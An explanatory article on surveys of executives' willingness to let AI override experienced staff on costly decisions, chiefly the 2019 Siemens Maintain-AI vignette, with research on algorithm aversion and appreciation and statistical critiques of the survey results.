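# Executives' willingness to let AI override experienced employees on costly decisions

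## What does it mean for an AI to override an experienced employee?

An AI overrides an employee when the two disagree and the company acts on the AI's judgment. In a typical example from factory maintenance, a forecasting model recommends an immediate, expensive refurbishment of an important machine because waiting raises the risk of a breakdown that would cost far more. The head of operations, who has run the plant for years and has inspected the machine, objects that the machine will last at least another year and that the model is too cautious. The work would stop production and delay orders. An executive has to choose between the two judgments, and a mistake in either direction could cost the company millions.

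In 2019, the engineering company Siemens and its research partner Longitude asked 515 senior industrial leaders about a scenario in which an AI and an experienced employee disagreed. According to Siemens' *Next-Gen Industrial AI*, 56% believed their organization would side with the AI. The meaning of that figure depends on how much power the AI has in the scenario, what kind of AI it is, and how well survey answers reflect actual decisions.

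### Who holds the authority

Surveys about trusting AI with decisions often fail to distinguish between three arrangements. In the mildest, the AI only advises. The model produces a forecast, and a maintenance engineer checks it and decides whether to order the work. The review *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) assumes this arrangement when it argues that operators and engineers must be able to verify a recommendation before acting on it. Decision authority, the right to make the choice that takes effect, stays with the people close to the machine, so an engineer who ignores the warning has overridden the AI.

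In the refurbishment dispute, an executive hears the model's recommendation and the employee's objection, and overrules the employee, a senior subordinate, on the strength of the model's forecast. Saying that the AI overrode the employee is convenient shorthand, since only the executive had the authority to do so. The executive could instead have backed the employee or ordered another inspection first.

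An AI can also change equipment settings without a person approving each change, which engineers call closed-loop control. An experienced operator may then learn of a disagreement with the AI only after the setting has changed. The company decided that the AI would prevail in such disagreements when it switched the system on. Before doing so, a company can run the AI in shadow mode, recording its choices alongside the staff's without acting on them.

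An executive who agrees to one of these arrangements may reject the others. For example, an executive may back the model on a single refurbishment and still refuse to let it shut down a production line by itself. In *Are you ready for next-gen industrial AI?*, Siemens asks how organizations will decide when a senior engineer disagrees with an AI's recommendation, and separately how far they will trust AI to control critical systems. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results covering more than 119,000 people and similarly distinguished AI as a tool from AI as an agent that makes decisions partly or wholly by itself. It found that the AI's capability and its role both significantly influence whether people accept it. Survey answers are therefore hard to interpret when the question doesn't specify the AI's role.

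### What kind of AI gives the advice

Predictive maintenance means using machine data to forecast failures and schedule repairs before they happen. The older practice is to service equipment at fixed intervals, whatever its condition. The most important quantity is remaining useful life, the estimated time until a machine fails given its current condition.

*Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues, 2026) shows where such an estimate comes from. The researchers used records that Nokia supplied for two types of device. For one type, they had data from 87 sensor channels, which they converted to hourly readings, and repair logs with the dates of failures. From these they calculated the number of days between each reading and the next logged failure, which the model learned to predict. They trained the model on the earlier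 part of the record and tested it on the later part. Using five hourly readings at a time, its predictions were off by 44 days on average, compared with 88 for the best conventional method they tried. Using 80 readings instead of five roughly halved the error again. An error of 44 days hardly matters when the model and the head of operations disagree by a year, but it matters a good deal when the question is whether the machine will get through this month's orders.

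A model of this kind works only from its sensors and its log. If the head of operations has noticed wear that no sensor registers, the employee has private information that is missing from the model's data. El-Ghoussani and colleagues also had to leave out readings with no later failure in the log, because the right answer for those readings is unknown. This removes long stretches of trouble-free running at the end of a record from the training data, which may tilt a model towards early warnings. A manager who calls the model too cautious could therefore be right, and not just acting out of pride.

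By contrast, a general-purpose language model, the kind behind a chatbot, is trained on all kinds of text and images and will answer almost any question and give reasons. Dimidov and Frank (2026), in *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, tested three of Google's Gemini models on simulated data about aircraft engines wearing out. Each model received a chart comparing an engine's sensor readings with those of similar engines that had run until they failed, and had to estimate the number of operating cycles left and give a short explanation. The best of the three had a typical error of 22.7 cycles (a root mean square, which counts large misses heavily), compared with 14.5 for a neural network trained on the sensor data. The weakest did slightly worse than guessing the average every time. A language model can also give different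 answers to the same question from one run to the next.

The language model's advantage is that it explains its forecasts. Dimidov and Frank read some of the explanations and found them broadly consistent with the charts, though they did not evaluate them systematically. An executive might well find a forecast with three clear sentences of reasoning more persuasive than a bare number, even though it was less accurate in this test. The accuracy gap may not last, since error fell steeply from the smallest Gemini model to the largest, and the comparison covered only the simplest part of the benchmark. But an executive asked about "the AI" in a survey could be thinking of either kind of system, and has different grounds for trusting each.

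### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists have long known that simple statistical formulas often forecast better than experts. Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in 1954 and found that the formulas did better, but people went on preferring the experts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this reluctance and proposed a cause. The term, in its original sense, means preferring a person's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is known to perform at least as well.

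In the main version of their experiment, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They received data on real former applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how each had done relative to classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first worked through 15 practice cases in which they saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true result. Others saw only the model's results or only their own, and a control group had no practice. Participants then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would count for ten forecasts, each of which paid a dollar if it was close enough.

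The model was the better bet in every condition of all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in a task ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the human's larger mistakes did not significantly reduce the number who bet on the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing it make the same mistake.

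In the study most relevant to the refurbishment dispute, of the five, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. Seeing the model err still made them less willing to bet on it, but overall they were more willing to do so than participants who chose between the model's forecasts and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues warn against relying on comparisons between experiments, but they suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. In the factory, that person is the head of operations. The executive is choosing between the model's forecast and someone else's, and so has less of a personal stake in the human forecast.

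Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are less reluctant to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A yes-or-no decision on a refurbishment leaves little room for such changes, unless the company can do part of the work now and the rest later.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference, which they named "algorithm appreciation" in their paper of that title. People who show it give the same advice more weight when told it comes from an algorithm than when told it comes from a person.

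Their method was to hold the advice constant and change the label. In one experiment 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164), and could then revise their guess. Some read that an algorithm had produced the number, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm did nothing except take the average. Logg and colleagues then computed the weight each person had put on the advice:

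weight on advice = (revised guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143, is told 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50%. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 45% when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 30% when it was labeled as coming from a person. Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice when they forecast the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to favor the human advice.

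Another experiment used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, but without practice rounds. When participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% tied their bonus to the algorithm. When they chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, 66% did. Again, people were more willing to set aside someone else's judgment than their own.

Experts behaved differently. Logg and colleagues asked 70 US national security professionals and 301 people from an online panel to estimate the weight in the photograph and to forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally start its exit from the European Union by a given date. The online participants gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whatever its label, and when the advice came from the algorithm, their forecasts were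 less accurate than the amateurs'. The accuracy result rests on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them, so the size of the gap deserves little trust. The finding that the professionals discounted advice is more reliable. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites this work as evidence that algorithm aversion is stronger among experts, which is a loose reading, because these experts also discounted advice from people and trusted their own judgment instead. A head of operations who dismisses a model may be doing the same, and might dismiss an outside consultant just as quickly.

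The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Participants in Logg's experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and the participants in Dietvorst's studies who had not seen the model make mistakes did not shun it either. Staff at a factory that has run a model for a year have seen its false alarms, so they are closer to the Dietvorst participants who had seen the model err. An executive who knows the model only from a summary of its results is closer to Logg's participants.

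Later reviews found that the preference depends heavily on the task. A meta-analysis described by MIT Sloan pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. It found that people tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't need personal tailoring, as in forecasting a product's sales. Predicting when a bearing will fail looks like that sort of task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI (−0.21 standard deviations), which they think is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

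### Willingness, behavior and good judgment

Stated willingness is what people say they would do. Researchers usually measure it with a vignette, a short invented situation that respondents judge. Respondents risk nothing by answering, and they don't have to deal afterward with an employee they overruled.

What people do when something is at stake can differ from the attitudes they report, even within a single sitting. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, most participants who rated the model and the human as equally trustworthy went on to bet on the human. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the meta-analysis that MIT Sloan describes, accordingly codes whether each study measured an attitude or a behavior. Predicting other people's behavior is harder still, as the 119 researchers showed, and the Siemens respondents were predicting what their organization would do. They presumably know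 their own companies better than academics know strangers on the internet, but their predictions still may not match what their companies would decide. Experiments are also limited by their small stakes. The largest bonus in the 2015 studies was $10, while the stakes of a real dispute are all the consequences of a wrong decision, including whether the company can undo it and whether anyone gets hurt.

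The number of executives willing to follow the model doesn't show whether they should. Following an AI's advice when the available evidence shows that it is wrong or unproven is overreliance, but rejecting good advice is also a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues could call their participants' choice an error because the researchers had the true results, and because the model and the humans worked from the same data. Here, the head of operations has inspected the machine, so rejecting the model's advice may be a sound use of information the model lacks, even though the same refusal in the laboratory would have been aversion to the algorithm.

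The outcome often doesn't show whether the model or the employee was right. If the company refurbishes the machine and it keeps running, nobody learns whether it would have failed without the work. If the company waits and the machine breaks down, waiting was costly, but the decision may still have been reasonable given what people knew at the time. To judge the model fairly, the company needs records of many machines, including some it left alone despite a warning.

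## What did the Siemens survey ask, and what did executives answer?

Siemens and Longitude finished questioning the 515 leaders in September 2019. Every respondent worked for an organization with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Of these, 158 worked in manufacturing and heavy industry, 117 in energy, 118 in urban infrastructure and 122 in transportation. By region, 148 were in Europe, 124 in Asia-Pacific and 122 in the United States and Canada, with the rest in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa.

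Siemens sorts respondents into the C-suite (the top executives), the people who report to it and the level below that. No level makes up more than 41% of the sample, so most respondents were senior managers below the C-suite, and "executives" is a slightly loose term for the group.

Respondents had to lead, help implement or know about their organization's existing or planned use of AI. This rule excluded people who would have been guessing, but also managers who had avoided AI because they doubted it. Siemens acknowledges that the sample is probably more enthusiastic about AI, and less resistant to it, than senior industrial leaders in general. Managers who have put time into an AI program also have a reason to predict that their company would follow its recommendations.

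ChatGPT came out three years after this survey, so hardly any of the respondents can have pictured a chatbot that argues for its recommendations in fluent prose. The AI in the main question is a forecasting model trained on machine data.

### Who paid for the survey

Siemens sells industrial AI, including the kind described in the question. Siemens (2025) announced a generative AI maintenance product as an extension of its Industrial Copilot, and the survey report mentions the company's 30 years of experience in the field. Longitude specializes in "thought leadership", research that companies publish to build their reputation. According to Research Live's *Financial Times buys Longitude*, the firm conducts surveys and plans and runs thought leadership campaigns for clients. In its own profile in UKTIN's *Longitude (Financial Times Company)*, Longitude says it partners with brands on "integrated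 marketing solutions".

Siemens' commercial interest doesn't necessarily make the numbers wrong. The report includes results that are unlikely to help sales, such as the 42% of respondents who said AI had failed to live up to the hype. The commercial interest is easier to see in the interpretation, which repeatedly treats siding with the AI as reasonable and looks for a bias to explain why executives would side with the experienced employee.

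The report also leaves out details that a reader would need to judge the sample. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) lists what pollsters should disclose in its *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a useful checklist even though the current version is newer than the survey. Siemens names the sponsor and the research firm, gives the closing date and explains who qualified. It doesn't say how Longitude found the respondents, whether it paid them, whether they answered online or by telephone, or whether anyone weighted the results, and it doesn't print the questionnaire. How Longitude recruited people matters most, because 515 volunteers from a commercial panel could give quite different answers from 515 people drawn at random from a list of industrial managers.

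### The Maintain-AI vignette

The refurbishment dispute comes from the survey's main vignette, which puts the respondent in charge of a busy factory. A newly installed model, Maintain-AI, recommends doing the expensive work immediately. The model was trained on 20 years of performance data from the machines' manufacturer, and it outperformed the factory's best people in a year-long pilot.

The head of operations, who has inspected the machines in person, adamantly disagrees, saying that Maintain-AI "clearly can't see what I can see" and will waste money on parts. In the versions in Siemens's manufacturing and energy chapters, the head of operations also has 20 years of industry experience. The respondent then chooses between the two, "all things being equal". The published results contain no third answer, such as sending in another inspector or refurbishing the most worn machine first.

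Siemens relies heavily on the pilot to interpret the answers. In the manufacturing chapter, it calls it "concerning" that 42% of that sector's respondents sided with the manager despite the pilot, and sees a potential bias against AI. NEMA (2021), the US trade association of electrical equipment makers, reprinted the passage in its magazine. But the vignette doesn't include the size of the model's advantage in the pilot, or how often the model was right when it and the staff disagreed. A model can outperform staff over a whole year because it is more consistent on routine machines, and still do worse than an experienced engineer on the few machines that look odd.

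The vignette doesn't say whether the people in the pilot had inspected the machines before making their forecasts, and this is the most important missing detail. If they had, the model beat people who could see everything the head of operations can see, and the objection is much weaker. If they worked from the same sensor data as the model, the pilot didn't measure the value of an inspection, and the manager has private information that nobody has tested. A respondent who assumed the second case could side with the manager without any bias against AI.

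The vignette has another flaw, which affects the 56% and the 44% equally. Maintain-AI recommends refurbishment and the manager recommends waiting, so anyone who wants to avoid a breakdown has to side with the AI. A respondent might choose refurbishment for that reason alone, and would have chosen it even if the manager had recommended it and the AI had recommended waiting.

The survey can't show how much of the 56% siding with the AI reflects trust in AI, because Longitude didn't test a version with the two recommendations swapped. If executives didn't care where the advice came from and 56% of them preferred to repair early, the survey would still have shown 56% siding with the AI. In that case, swapping the roles for half the sample would have led only 44% of that half to follow the AI, and the average of the two halves would have been 50%. The survey could also understate trust in AI.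 Refurbishment brings a definite bill and definite delays, while the breakdown is only a risk, so some respondents may have rejected the AI's advice because they disliked the bill.

### How the answers divided

The 56% who expected their organization to side with Maintain-AI come to about 288 people, against 227 (44%) for the head of operations.

Their answers are about what their organization would do, which is also how Siemens frames the issue on the survey's web page. Since most of these respondents had superiors, many were partly predicting someone else's decision. A manager might personally trust the head of operations but expect a board that had just paid for the model to insist on using it. Another might trust the model but expect colleagues to side with a respected veteran. People may speak more frankly about their company's habits than about their own, but their answers don't show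 what they would do themselves.

As the figure spread, it came to be reported as what executives themselves would do, rather than what their organizations would do. McKendrick (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence will Power Most Factories and Facilities*, wrote that 56% of executives "said they would accept the decision" of the AI model. *Would you trust the algorithm?* (2021), an article on the Romanian energy news site Energynomics, reported that 56% "decided to accept" it. Siemens had already blurred the distinction in its own report. The chapters on energy and Europe describe what "they", the respondents, would do, while the main chapter and the one on manufacturing describe what the organization would do. It is safer to cite the result as being about organizations.

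Siemens published the result for two of the four sectors and three of the five regions. The table's last column gives the margin of error each figure would have if the respondents were a random sample.

| Group | Respondents | Expect their organization to side with the AI | Margin of error if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 515 | 56% | ±4.3 points |
| Manufacturing and heavy industry | 158 | 58% | ±7.7 |
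| Energy | 117 | 56% | ±9.0 |
| Europe | 148 | 49% | ±8.1 |
| North America | 122 | 59% | ±8.7 |
| Asia-Pacific | 124 | 60% | ±8.6 |

For the whole sample the calculation is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 515) ≈ 0.043

In 95 of 100 random samples of this size, the result would fall within 4.3 points of the true share. If the survey's sample was random, the true share would lie between about 52% and 60%, so a majority for the AI would be fairly secure, though perhaps thin.

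The assumption is generous. The pollster Langer (2026) quotes AAPOR's view that a margin of sampling error is "misleading" for samples of people who volunteered. If Longitude's respondents came from such a pool, the margins reflect only chance variation in who was selected and leave out the larger problem of who was in the pool. They are still useful as a minimum. If a difference between two groups could easily be due to chance in a random sample, it deserves no more confidence in this one.

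The difference between the two sectors is well within that range. The European result needs more care because Siemens bases an argument on it. The European edition of Siemens' *Next-Gen Industrial AI Regional Spotlight* contrasts Europe's near-even split with a "strong tilt" towards the AI elsewhere, and suggests that some European organizations may be averse to change or biased against AI specifically.

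Europe and Asia-Pacific are 11 points apart, but the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. It is about 1.8 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between groups this size), and the conventional threshold is 1.96. If the regions did not really differ, a gap at least this wide would still appear in about 7% of samples.

Comparing Europe with everyone else in the survey gives a slightly stronger result. The figure for the other 367 respondents is about 59%, and z is about 2.0, barely above the usual threshold for statistical significance. But Siemens rounds its percentages, and the respondent counts consistent with the published figures give z values from 1.8 to 2.2. Europe also stands out only because it had the lowest figure, and the lowest of several groups will often look unusual by chance. There may well be a real difference, but this question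 alone is weak evidence of it.

The regional figures also don't track how much respondents have benefited from AI. The North Americans sided with the AI about as often as the Asia-Pacific group, though only 43% of them reported a significant benefit from AI so far, against 61% of the Asia-Pacific group and 51% of the Europeans. The North Americans were also the least likely of the three groups to expect AI to control their valuable equipment by itself within five years, so willingness to side with AI in a dispute evidently doesn't track that expectation either.

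### Who should choose the daily settings?

In the survey's second scenario, a group of senior employees meets every morning to forecast how the day will unfold and adjust the plant's settings accordingly. Their forecasts are accurate enough to be useful half the time. The company also has a digital twin, a computer simulation of its operations updated with live data, and an AI model that uses the twin to make the same kind of forecasts. According to Siemens' *AI in the Energy Industry*, the survey asked how accurate this model, called AI-Sim, would have to be before it could take over from the group and control the settings autonomously. This is known as closed-loop control, and it gives the AI much more authority than following one of its recommendations about repairs would.

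| Accuracy the AI would need | All respondents | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal to the staff) | 10% | 7% |
| 60% | 48% | 62% |
| 70% | 22% | 19% |
| 80% | 12% | 4% |
| 90% | 5% | 7% |
| 100% | 1% | 2% |
| Would never hand over control | 1% | 0% |

Only one respondent in ten would switch to an AI that merely equaled the staff. Another 48% wanted 60% accuracy, and Siemens puts the remainder, who wanted more than that or would never switch, at 42%. (The columns don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.)

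Only about five of the 515 executives said that their organization would never give up control, and about as many demanded perfection, which amounts to the same thing. Everyone else named a level of accuracy that a machine might reach, and an advantage of ten points or less was enough for 58%. Executives seemed more willing to give AI control here than in the Maintain-AI scenario, where 44% would have passed over the system even after it had outperformed the best staff for a year. One possible reason is that the second scenario involves a committee with a mediocre record rather than a named colleague with a specific objection, but the scenarios differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove this.

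Europe stands out much more clearly here. Only 8% of European respondents would switch at equal performance and 34% at 60% accuracy, while 57% wanted more than that. In both North America and Asia-Pacific, 49% were satisfied with 60% accuracy and 39% wanted at least 70%. Among all respondents outside Europe, about 36% wanted more than 60% accuracy. The gap between that and Europe's 57% has a z-score of about 4.4, which would almost never occur by chance in a random sample. The survey therefore gives fairly strong evidence of European caution about permanent control of the plant, but only weak evidence of it in a disagreement over one repair.

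Answers to the two questions also diverged among energy respondents. They were less demanding than others about the daily settings, where 69% would have accepted 50% or 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% of respondents outside the sector. But they sided with Maintain-AI exactly as often as the sample as a whole. If a single trust in AI drove both answers, energy respondents should have been more accepting than others on both questions.

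The survey then asked how long the AI would have to sustain the required performance before it took over. Siemens combines the two answers to identify "fast adopters", the 20% of respondents who would accept 50% to 70% accuracy and wanted to see it for less than six months. 80% of all respondents accepted accuracy in that range, but about three-quarters of them wanted to watch the AI for longer.

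Siemens describes the fast adopters as probably "more confident than reckless". It notes that 58% of them have an in-house team building AI, compared with 38% of all respondents, and that 74% say their organization has all the skills it needs to manage AI's current safety risks, compared with 53%. Experience with AI could have taught these people how long a trial needs to be, but it's also possible that enthusiasts both build AI teams and rate their own skills highly. The survey didn't test the skills that respondents reported.

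### Is it irrational to want a better AI?

Siemens argues that, on "a purely rational level", an organization should switch to the AI as soon as it performs as well as the staff, because this would free the employees' mornings. *AI in the Energy Industry* attributes demands for better performance to an arguably stronger "emotional (irrational) aversion". Nine out of ten respondents gave an answer that is irrational by this standard.

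The argument depends on the AI being cheaper than the employees. Siemens explains in a footnote that the model is already in place, so its purchase price no longer counts, and that running it should cost less than the employees' time. Respondents "could reasonably deduce" this, Siemens writes, but Longitude left it out of the question to limit bias. A respondent who imagined paying for licenses, maintenance and data engineers would have had good reason to want the AI to outperform the employees.

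A hit rate also leaves out how much the misses cost. Both the staff and the AI fail half the time, but one may fail by a little and the other by a lot. Suppose that a useful setting is worth the same whoever chose it. Let *c* be what the company saves each morning by canceling the meeting, after paying to run the AI. Switching then pays only if:

*c* > ½ × (average cost of an AI miss − average cost of a staff miss)

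If canceling the meeting saves $300 and the AI's misses cost on average $1,000 more than the staff's, the company saves $300 each morning but loses $500. Experienced staff may recognize an unusual day and leave the settings alone, while a model may, with high confidence, push the plant into conditions it has never operated in. Or the model may be steadier than the staff, in which case the company should switch even if the AI's hit rate is a little lower. The scenario doesn't include how much each side's misses cost, so equal hit rates aren't enough to decide whether to switch.

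There is also the problem of finding out how good the AI is. Siemens itself expects many organizations to run the AI in shadow mode until everyone is convinced. How long that takes depends on how large an advantage the company is trying to detect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives a formula for such problems in its engineering statistics handbook, on a page about the share of defective products. In NIST's *Sample sizes required*, the minimum number of observations for a two-sided test is:

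N = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

In this case p₀ is the staff's known hit rate of 0.5 and p₁ is the 0.6 that the AI may have. The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm. At 1.96, an AI that is really no different from the staff has a 5% chance of appearing different. The value of z₂ sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real advantage, and 0.84 gives a power of 80%. With one forecast each morning, the result is:

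N = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 194 days

NIST also gives a correction to account for hits being whole numbers, which adds another ten days. A plant that sets its machines seven days a week would need more than six months, and one that works five days a week would need about nine months.

Shorter trials are risky. After 30 mornings, an AI that is no better than the staff still has about an 18% chance of showing a hit rate of 60% or more. A trial of 26 five-day weeks, the most a fast adopter would wait, gives 130 mornings and would detect a true 60% hit rate only about 63% of the time. With the same risks of error, an AI with a 70% hit rate would need only about 47 mornings, so if an executive demands 70%, the company could confirm it within one quarter.

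Even 194 days is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that each morning's result is independent. A bad batch of raw material can spoil a week of forecasts, and those seven mornings then provide less information than seven independent tests would. The calculation also assumes that the staff's 50% hit rate is known exactly. If the company had to measure both hit rates, using separate periods of equal length, each period would have to last about 388 days. Scoring the staff and the AI on the same mornings could shorten this, depending on how often both succeed or fail together.

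This arithmetic doesn't fully justify the respondents' caution. The survey had separate questions about accuracy and the length of the trial, so someone worried about a lucky streak could have accepted 50% accuracy and asked for two years of evidence. And a company that cared only about average results, had no prior doubts about the AI and could switch back at any time wouldn't need statistical certainty. If the AI looked as good as the employees, the company's best guess would be that it was, and using it would save the cost of the meeting while the company learned more.

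Uncertainty does justify a higher bar when those conditions fail. If new systems usually do worse in service than in their trials, a system that measured 50% in a trial will probably score lower in service. If the senior employees move to other work and lose their feel for the plant, going back becomes expensive. *AI in the Energy Industry* makes a similar allowance for the length of trial respondents wanted, which it says arguably reflects the risk. The same risk could also explain why they wanted higher accuracy, but Siemens attributes that to emotion.

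Siemens also considers keeping both the AI and the morning meeting, but rejects the idea. One of them would be redundant if they always agreed, and somebody would have to settle any disagreement, which may delay the work. Siemens also expects one of the two to become dominant in time. This overlooks what a company can learn from the disagreements. If the staff and the AI tend to make mistakes on different days, a disagreement is a reason to check more carefully, and the company could let the AI handle routine days and keep the meeting for the others. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often they disagree and how much the delay costs, and the scenario includes neither figure.

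So the 10% who would switch at equality may have reasoned well, given the costs Siemens had in mind. The answers of the other 90% could reflect prejudice against machines, but they could just as easily reflect prudence about costs the question didn't specify.

### How much was at stake?

Neither scenario states how much money could be lost. Maintain-AI recommends "high-cost" work to prevent a "much more costly" repair, so respondents had to imagine the amounts. The head of a components maker with $100 million in revenue may have thought of a few hundred thousand dollars, while someone at a power company with a hundred times that revenue may have thought of tens of millions. The press features describe a decision with "major financial consequences", which is reasonable but more definite than the scenario itself.

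The Energynomics article opens with the question of how a reader's answer would change if an error could cause significant financial losses or even human injury, but it includes no results on that point. All respondents seem to have received essentially the same dispute, with no costs stated. The energy chapter describes the machines as "mission-critical", a phrase missing from the main version, but Siemens doesn't say whether energy respondents read different wording or whether the chapter's writer added the phrase.

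Comparing the two scenarios can't show whether executives trust AI more when less is at stake. A bad daily setting presumably costs less than a wrecked machine, but the scenarios also differ in how much authority the AI receives, how good its record is and whether a colleague objects. Any of these differences could explain why executives were more relaxed about daily settings.

Longitude measured willingness once, at a cost that each respondent had to imagine. We therefore can't tell from the 56% whether executives' willingness to follow the AI grows with the size of the loss or falls sharply beyond some point. A better test would have randomly assigned respondents to versions of the same vignette in which the stakes were a $50,000 repair, a $5 million repair, or a failure that could injure someone.

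## What do executives say now about AI against human judgment?

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure how much executives themselves trust AI, whereas Siemens asked what their organizations would do. AI has also changed, so executives answering now are likely to think of the generative AI on their office computers, which can respond to any business question, rather than a forecasting model built for one factory.

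### Charter's survey of office workers

Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers in August 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*). All of them used AI at work and had employers with at least 100 staff. The sample included 503 executives, counting vice presidents, owners and founders as well as the C-suite.

| Group | Respondents | Trust AI more than their own judgment | Margin of error if random |
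|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% | ±4.1 points |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% | ±2.4 |
| Other staff | 2,952 | 16.3% | ±1.3 |

The headlines were correct that executives were twice as likely as ordinary workers to trust AI over themselves. However, two in three executives did not say they trusted AI over themselves, even though the sample included only people who use AI.

The main divide on this question is between people who manage others and people who don't. The gap between executives and other staff is about 7.5 times its standard error, so it would almost never occur by chance in a random sample. The two-point difference between executives and managers is well within the range of chance. Charter's co-authors wrote that executives hand their thinking over to AI "more than anyone", but on this question managers did so at least as often.

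Charter also asked about trusting AI over a knowledgeable colleague. This is the closest recent match to the Siemens dispute, because it also compares AI with a person who knows the subject. Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, and International Business Times' *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (2026) both report only that executives were more than twice as likely as workers to favor the AI, without giving the percentages. A ratio of two could mean 10% of executives against 5% of workers, or 80% against 40%. It therefore doesn't show whether most executives would now back the AI against the head of operations, and it can't be compared with the 56% from 2019.

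According to Batchelder, 81% of executives said they always or usually check the facts in AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubt. This is again a ratio without the underlying percentages, but the figure for workers can be at most about 30%, because the figure for executives cannot exceed 100%.

Executives can check AI output often and still often use output they doubt. An executive may check a figure, fail to confirm it and put it in the presentation anyway. This is close to overreliance, but how much it matters depends on the use. A doubtful sentence in an internal memo matters less than a doubtful forecast behind a $5 million repair, and the ratio includes both.

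### Three answers from the same 300 executives

Wakefield Research surveyed 300 C-level executives at US companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion for the software company SAP, which sponsored the survey and published the results in March 2025. SAP's *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (2025) reports that 44% would override, based on AI insights, a decision they had already planned to make, 38% would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf, and 74% have more confidence in AI than in certain people for advice.

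SAP published two versions of whom executives were comparing with AI. The press release refers to "their family and friends", while SAP's infographic, *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025), refers to "their colleagues and friends" and specifies business advice. An executive who prefers a chatbot's advice on an acquisition to a relative's may still trust the finance director more. The infographic's wording combines colleagues with friends, so a respondent thinking mainly of friends could agree with it while still trusting colleagues over AI.

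Press reports generally used the wording that mentions colleagues, and sometimes added to it. AI Magazine's *SAP* reported that 74% of executives trust AI more than human colleagues "when making critical strategic decisions", a condition that appears in neither of SAP's wordings. Readers of that article would reasonably take the figure for a result about high-stakes decisions.

The 44% figure is also reported in two ways, which differ over who makes the final decision. In the press release, the executive overrides the decision after hearing from the AI. In the infographic, leaders would trust generative AI "to override a decision they were planning to make", which sounds as though the AI decides. Fortune (2025) described the same people as deferring to the AI's reasoning over their own insights. But an executive who drops a plan because the AI identified an overlooked risk has taken advice,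 and may have understood the risk once it was pointed out.

That sort of help accounts for much of these executives' AI use. Shein (2025), in *Trust AI or Peers More for Advice*, reports that 52% rely on it for data analysis and recommendations, 48% to identify risks they had missed and 47% to suggest alternative strategies, none of which requires a colleague to be wrong.

Shein also reports a split within the sample. Among executives who sit on a board, 85% favored AI's advice, against 58% of those who don't. Together with the overall 74%, these figures reveal roughly how many of the 300 were board members. If *b* is their share of the sample, then:

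85*b* + 58(1 − *b*) = 74, so *b* ≈ 0.59

So about six in ten respondents sat on a board. If only two in ten had, and each group's answers had stayed the same, the headline figure would have been about 63%. Changing the mix of respondents can move the result by more than ten points, even with the same question.

### Confluent and TeamViewer

In a survey of 200 UK private-sector leaders published in March 2026, 62% said they use AI to make most of their decisions, 70% second-guess themselves when AI disagrees with them, and 46% rely on AI more than on colleagues. Confluent, a data software company now owned by IBM, sponsored the survey, and the market research agency 3Gem conducted it. The figures come from Solis's summary of the main results in *AI Is Changing More Than Work, It's Rewiring Executive Decision-Making*.

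The last of these is most like the Siemens question because the alternative to AI is colleagues. But an executive can rely on AI more than on colleagues and still believe the colleagues when the two disagree. A founder may ask a chatbot 20 questions a day because it answers at once, yet trust the operations manager on the most important one. In a random sample of 200, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way, so the survey can't show whether the true share is above or below half.

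The 70% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because careful people second-guess themselves after a disagreement. It also doesn't measure how often these leaders then changed their minds, or whether they were right to. Futurism nonetheless presents the survey as evidence that business leaders are outsourcing much of their thinking to chatbots. The 62% figure might support that reading better, depending on what "use AI to make" a decision means. The phrase could cover both leaders who let the AI choose and leaders who only have it tidy up a spreadsheet before they decide.

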